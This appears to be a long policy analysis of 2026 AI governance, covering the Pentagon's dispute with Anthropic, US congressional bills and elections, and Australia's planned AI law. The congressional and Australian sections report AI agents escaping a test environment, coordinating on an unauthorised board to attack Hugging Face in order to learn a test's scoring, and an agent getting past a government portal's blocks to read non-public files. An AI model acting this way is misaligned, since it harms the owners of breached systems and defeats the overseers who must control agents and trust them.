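When the Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two federal courts. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security in March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. The government was Anthropic's customer in this dispute, and a customer can make a supplier drop safeguards as well as adopt stronger ones.

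### From contract to break

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two cases. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

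That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could study only a few of those records, but a model could go through millions and list everyone who attended a protest.

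In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he told Amodei that the company's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

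Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

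### Two designations and two wider bans

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems without the procedure a contractor normally gets before losing the right to federal work. Congress wrote the two laws behind these designations mainly with hostile foreigners in mind. It passed the first, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared that someone could hide malicious code in equipment bought on a global market. It passed the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018, soon after the government had ordered agencies to remove Russian antivirus software.

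Hegseth used both laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). This difference in wording helps explain why one court set aside a designation and another upheld one.

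| Measure | What it forbade | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Any federal agency to use Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic to supply national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon to use Claude, and contractors to use it in Pentagon work | An appeals court upheld it |

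The government's lawyers read section 3252 narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth had announced a far broader ban, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it.

A buyer's leverage usually depends on the size of its contract, and the Pentagon's was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company had reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, but even $1 billion would have been ten times what the Pentagon was paying. Most of the pressure on Anthropic therefore came from the threat to its business with other customers.

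### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, or see what soldiers ask it. The government did not contest this, but argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

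The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

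She also found that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because the law covers covert sabotage and the company had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had to consider milder measures before designating a supplier, and she found no sign that he had. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The appeals court and Judge Henderson's dissent

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

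Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and that this had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

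ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the 2018 act. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's views on regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Whitford (2026). In her dissent she wrote that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not safety restrictions that an American company openly builds into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

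The two courts agree in part, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But they relied on different accounts of the technology. Lin found that the military's terms of use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas thought the company could enforce the terms by training them into the model.

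Lin is right about the versions the military already had, judging by the evidence in her order. The refusals described there came from the ordinary commercial Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas has a stronger point about future versions, because the Pentagon tests each one before approving it but tests can miss problems. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every other developer's model is a black box too, so this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

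The courts also disagreed about motive. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, which supports the appeals court's view. The breadth of the measures supports Lin's, since a buyer that only wants a dependable product does not need to stop other companies from trading with the supplier. Anthropic had also irritated the administration by supporting AI regulation and spending money on elections to promote it. The government probably had both motives. The appeals court did not have to rule on Trump's order or Hegseth's announcement, which look most like punishment.

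Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

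### Who should decide what the military may do

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide how to use force. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can punish officers who break them. Nobody elected Amodei, and he cannot see the classified information that commanders act on. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, published Thayer's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and keeping control over its lawful uses.

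Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A captain cannot wait for the company's permission when drones are approaching the ship. Another supplier might also set limits that Anthropic's supporters would like much less. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. People who think he was wrong have reason to hesitate before giving AI companies the same power.

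These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. They may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, since a contractor could build it into a weapon without the department's knowledge. They do not justify stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or forbidding an aircraft maker to use it in its payroll office. On this view, the designation the appeals court upheld is much easier to defend than Trump's order or Hegseth's announcement. But the Pentagon could have ended its own use of Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, as Yale Journal on Regulation points out, and it instead chose to call Anthropic a security risk.

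The officials' conduct also makes it hard to believe they thought Anthropic would sabotage them. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency began to use it, according to press reports cited in Lin's order.

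"All lawful uses" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because no act of Congress bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a defence secretary can change it. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, accepting the limits would have made little practical difference to it. A statute would be better than a secretary's assurance or a company's terms of service, because it would apply to every supplier and voters could have it changed.

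### Limits on use and loss of control

The dispute was mostly about what people may do with a model that works as they want it to. Loss of control is a different problem, which developers try to prevent by training models to follow instructions, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down. A ban on mass surveillance doesn't address loss of control, since a government could carry out the surveillance with a perfectly obedient model. The ban on autonomous weapons has more to do with control, because an unreliable model in such a weapon could kill someone without a person checking its decision first.

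Lin's order contains no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to weaken its training against loss of control. The Pentagon's complaint was that a model might disobey the people operating it. AI safety researchers also worry about behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model, and the military is right to want to know about it. A contract could require the developer to disclose every restriction it has trained into a model and let the Pentagon test for any it did not disclose.

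The appeals court's reasoning could still harm safety work. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons in much the same way as they train them to refuse anything else. An army laboratory doing vaccine research might ask a model for help with a dangerous virus and be refused, just as a stranger would be. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, that refusal could become grounds for a designation. The defence secretary would still have to find a serious risk to national security and explain why milder measures would not work, so most refusals probably would not lead to a designation. But a developer that depends on military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less often.

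Military purchasing can also improve safety. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, its staff and the companies hosting the model run tests based on how they plan to use it. If the model fails, the Pentagon, unlike AISI, can block its use, at least in its own systems. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### What other developers accepted

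OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman said the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The excerpts OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and barred using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

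OpenAI also said it would keep full discretion over the technical safeguards on its models. If it does, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same kind of built-in restriction that it called a security risk at Anthropic. This suggests that officials objected more to a company claiming the right to overrule them than to the safeguards themselves.

The penalty probably did not cause rivals to accept these terms. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause in January, and he told Amodei before the break that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the clause a few days earlier. But the exclusion did directly replace a supplier that insisted on the two limits with others whose terms mostly restate existing law.

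The penalty is more likely to influence the next company that considers refusing. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Some people at rival companies therefore want limits that their employers might now hesitate to demand.

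Anthropic has not given in, and it had the money to refuse. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after selling $81.3 billion of shares, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A start-up that depends on defence contracts would find it much harder to resist. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, because it would not allow Claude to be used in weapons development or battlefield management. Those restrictions go far beyond the two that Lin's order describes.

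The claim that the state made matters worse is therefore partly right. The government made it riskier for a company to refuse a military use it considers dangerous, and gained little that it could not have got by switching suppliers. But there is no evidence so far that any developer has weakened its protections against loss of control as a result.

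## Congress and the 2026 elections

Congress could pass a law to settle disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but by early December 2026 it had passed none on frontier models. Two events that summer had made members of both parties more willing to pass one, however, and in November voters gave the Democrats control of both houses.

### A break-in and a resignation

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says the agents escaped their test environment through previously unknown software flaws and were looking for an answer key. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation of the attack in late August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation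 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The break-in nearly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it had an identifiable victim, and Hugging Face disclosed it within days.

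Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He said one reason was that AI developers' own staff sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). He was reporting what his colleagues believed and gave no new evidence about any model. The heads of the main developers had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. But Coxon had given up a job to give his warning, and the Hugging Face attack was still recent. Within days OpenAI called for mandatory rules and Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace. Shares in AI-related companies fell around the world.

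Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that these two events did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. The dates suggest he is partly right. Members introduced the two main House bills on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A week is too short to draft a system of audits, so the attack drew attention to proposals that already existed. It had a clearer effect in September, when Senate leaders were working on their own bill and other members cited the attack by name.

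### The bills of 2026

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of the proposals. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) adds that the Frontier Act would require incident reports. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers the power to order a shutdown.

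| Proposal | Main sponsors | Duties of developers | Powers of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources; incident reports | License the assessors; suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
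| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Guidelines only | Develop ways to track and control AI agents |
| Senate draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Show that they take reasonable care to prevent harm | Send in government auditors; block unsafe models, with a role for the courts |

The Frontier Act would fill the largest gap in American AI law by letting the commerce secretary halt the development of a model before anyone outside the company had used it. In June the Commerce Department could only stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and it had to stretch export law to do that. The word "imminent" in the act might weaken the new power, because an official would need good evidence that the danger was close, and most of that evidence would come from the audits.

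A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. In that case, a duty to monitor agents would have been more useful than a duty to have a kill switch.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Part of their definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already exceed most people at many mental tasks and fail at others, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough to meet the definition.

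The Senate draft had the best chance, since Thune led the Senate and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. By 16 September, the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

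Time was short because the House was due to leave after the week of 14 September and return only after the elections. President Trump said that existing law was enough, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. Reuters reports that the negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have to block a model, and that part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

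Preemption of this kind divided people who otherwise wanted a law. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than fifteen other organisations set minimum terms. They wanted the government to set binding standards, independent evaluators to examine models, and states to keep the right to go further. A senator who accepted preemption to win Republican votes would therefore have lost some of the bill's natural supporters.

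Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Tabarrok had cited Blumenthal's questions to Sam Altman in 2023 as a sign that politicians would miss the point of AI safety. Blumenthal's later work is some evidence against that view, although it had not yet produced a law.

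### What voters were worried about

In its exit poll on 3 November, NBC News asked voters how much data centres had mattered to their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent called them "crucial" and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. Most other accounts describe the question as one about "AI and data centres", and the total of 56 per cent soon became the standard evidence that AI had decided the election. Wiblin was pleased with the result but thought AI was only its fourth or fifth most important cause.

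Both can be true, because a voter can call any number of issues major without ranking them. If 85 per cent had said so of prices, 75 per cent of corruption and 65 per cent of the state of democracy, AI and data centres would have come fourth with 56 per cent. Nazzaro and Frazin do rank the economy, fuel prices, corruption and democracy above data centres. Before the election, a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters put data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

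A high rating also does not show that an issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News interviewed thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. In the NBC poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. People who live near one worry about electricity bills and water, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings also represent a fear of losing one's job to AI. In another NBC question, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports, but voters would have given that answer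 whether they expected unemployment or extinction.

Wiblin cites two results that are more relevant. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. The first result appears to come from a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, which asked about rules for "AI safety and data security", so someone who mainly feared the theft of personal data could easily have agreed. If that is the source, most Americans already wanted rules a year before the Hugging Face attack, and the events of 2026 increased their concern about the issue more than they changed their opinions.

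The difference matters because Congress could satisfy many of these voters without regulating frontier models. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and by one count they sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill may be good, but it would not help anyone find out whether a model can escape from a test. Construction bans could slow developers a little, although some analysts expect the projects to move to other states.

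Public anger still helps advocates of rules for frontier AI, even if it is mostly about other issues. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear being at odds with voters much more than the industry's campaign money.

### Two campaign networks

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic may sincerely support regulation, but it would also benefit from having allies in Congress.

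Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (about 59 per cent) won. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (about 85 per cent) won. Two of the 48 races were still open when NDTV Profit reported these figures. Based on the success rates, Leading the Future looks like the clear winner.

A network can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future put most of its money behind likely winners, and most of its riskier picks lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Its losing candidates included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First also backed likely winners, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

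Money spent in a safe seat can still matter, because the real contest there is the party's primary. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Leading the Future entering several Republican primaries where an outside group could prove decisive. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks spent heavily on primaries and mostly stayed out of general elections. The final tally of successes doesn't distinguish candidates who needed a network's help in the primary from those who never needed it.

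Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. NDTV Profit suggests his defeat was the industry network's most prominent achievement. The figure of 41 out of 48 covers only candidates the network supported, so it does not include this race.

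It is also unclear whether the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat. He had almost twice as much outside money on his side, so spending alone cannot explain the result. The attacks may have been more persuasive than the praise, or voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

The network also wanted to influence politicians who were watching. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the network was trying to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting AI safety. If one expensive defeat persuades twenty members of Congress to keep quiet, it is worth far more to the network than a seat. A member who has been scared off introducing a bill leaves little evidence of it, but state politicians show no sign of fear. The governor of Illinois signed a stricter law than New York's within weeks of Bores' defeat,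 and California adopted two more laws in September.

The victory also cost the network donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Politicians who win with a network's help can still oppose its positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The money's influence on Congress cannot yet be measured, because that would require knowing which bills passed, failed or grew weaker because of it, and the new Congress has not yet voted on any.

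### The votes needed for a law

The Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). In the House, they had 260 seats to the Republicans' 173 after the Associated Press called a recounted Minnesota race for the Democrat on 3 December (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Two Louisiana districts were due to hold runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). The new members take their seats in January 2027.

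Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If every Democrat supports an AI bill, it needs four Republican votes. Several Republicans might support one, since Hawley already wants a law and Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A united Democratic Party would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators and 30 of the 173 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats won both Louisiana seats. An override is harder in the Senate, because a quarter of the Republicans there would have to defy their own president.

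Opponents need far fewer votes, since thirty-four senators can sustain a veto even if the whole House is against them. This makes Leading the Future's habit of backing likely winners look more sensible, because a network that wants to prevent a law needs only a minority of senators.

Neither party will vote as a bloc on every bill, and the leaders may not find time for AI. Democrats are preparing an agenda for their first 100 days focused on the cost of living, health care and investigations of the president, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate, has promised to make AI a top priority too.

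### Wiblin's four routes around a veto

Wiblin suggests four things Congress could do while Trump remains opposed to regulation. One is to pass measures that both parties already like. He expects large majorities to support requiring developers to protect their weights from Chinese theft and tightening controls on chip exports, and perhaps also whistleblower protection, incident reports and kill switches.

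Chip controls have made the most progress since the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties have demanded tighter export controls. This supports Wiblin's forecast that such measures are popular, but it is not evidence that a majority supports controlling what American developers do. Protecting model weights would reduce the risk of theft and make any later limit on a model easier to enforce.

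Wiblin also wants to use bills that Congress almost has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A president who vetoes one also loses things he wants. In July the House passed its version of the defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier. At the start of December members were still trying to add chip controls to the year-end bill. The Pentagon would learn about its own systems from the incident programme, but the programme would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

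Wiblin most wants such a deal to secure proper funding for CAISI. A defence bill can authorise spending, but a separate act has to provide the money. Opponents can use the same route, and tried to put preemption in the defence bill in 2025. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left technology companies' legal immunity in place, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The override is an encouraging precedent for anyone who can attach a small AI measure to a bill with that much support.

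The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials. Confirmation takes a simple majority, so from January the Democrats could reject a nominee without Republican votes. Wiblin considers this the least important route, and he is probably right, because the president can leave a post to an acting official for months or create positions that need no vote, as he did when he put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

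Hearings look more promising, since a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. Wiblin would ask developers which models they are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Some answers would give officials information that no federal law now requires developers to disclose. Huang appeared before Congress twice after the election, once in private and once in public, which showed that even this Congress would question a chief executive about a scandal. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that he did little to ease members' concerns.

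The new majority has not agreed on which committees should question witnesses about AI. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, wants a select committee on AI, but Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their own authority. Several committees could compete for the same famous witnesses without any of them asking the technical questions.

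In 2023 Schumer organised nine private forums on AI, where senators met technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy helped defeat the bills of that period, because neither the press nor the public understood why the bills were needed. They want open hearings this time. Openness is valuable, but the open 2023 hearing with Altman produced no law either. The committees will also need staff who can tell when a witness has avoided the question.

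Wiblin does not think these routes are enough. He wants developers to slow down while their models are at about human level, so they have time to test them, and he sees no majority large enough to impose that over a veto. He guesses it would take another shock at least as great as the summer's.

### Preparing for the next warning shot

Such a shock could be an attack like the one on Hugging Face that also interrupts a service people use every day, or something much worse, such as a rogue system that nobody can fully shut down. Wiblin thinks the willingness to act could grow 10- or 100-fold within days, so he wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

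The Senate's failure in September suggests that a draft bill is much more useful if its likely supporters have already agreed on the compromises. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced a version of their bill in 2023, but the hard questions, such as preemption and who may block a model, were still open when the issue got attention.

A law prepared in advance can still be unwise. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. It could move that fast partly because the Justice Department had been asking for some of the surveillance powers for years. Legislators who had refused those powers earlier had little time to read the bill. Congress set several of the powers to expire at the end of 2005 but made most of those permanent in 2006. People who draft AI laws in advance should therefore expect an emergency measure to outlast the emergency, even if it has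 an expiry date.

Wiblin expects the politics of a crisis to be quite different from today's. Lawmakers who know little about AI would take charge, the public would be furious, and hurting the companies might become an aim in itself. He thinks the slogan would be "ban superintelligence". That is easy to understand, but a ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply and a way to find violations, such as the chip tracking Peter Barnett proposes.

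A punitive law could also make the next accident harder to detect. If Congress imposed prison sentences for any escape by an agent, developers would have a strong reason to search less carefully and to conceal what they found. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have addressed this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could do the same for developers that report an incident quickly, and reserve its harshest penalties for those that hide one.

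## Australia: an intrusion by an AI agent and a promise of law

The attack on Hugging Face did not lead to an American law. Australian ministers revealed that an AI agent had broken into a government website and done very little damage, and within seven weeks they promised a law. Australia has no company that trains frontier models, so its plan depends on what it can demand from developers based abroad.

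### Twelve weeks without notice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health tried to get data from a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal blocked it several times, but the agent found a way in. It could then read non-public files and write data to an internal server, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model was a prototype still in training. OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records, and Arab 48 notes that the information it obtained later became public.

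OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while checking its models for unintended behaviour. On 10 September it emailed a general government address that staff checked once a day. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the intrusion public on 23 September and complained to Sam Altman. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Reuters thought the intrusion might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

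The government set up a task force the next day. At the end of the month it told departments to urgently check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI answered questions at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, and six days later the committee on AI sent Albanese its early advice. He announced his plan on 10 November.

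OpenAI gave notice of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. The company learned of it in August, so at least 44 of those days passed before it knew, and at most 40 afterwards. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely, or the Australian government to detect the intrusion on its own.

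### Policy before the incident

Australia had already changed direction twice. In 2024 a Senate committee asked for an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Ed Husic, then industry minister, also planned ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI. In December 2025 the government dropped them, which Johnson (2025) described in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* as giving business "what it wants".

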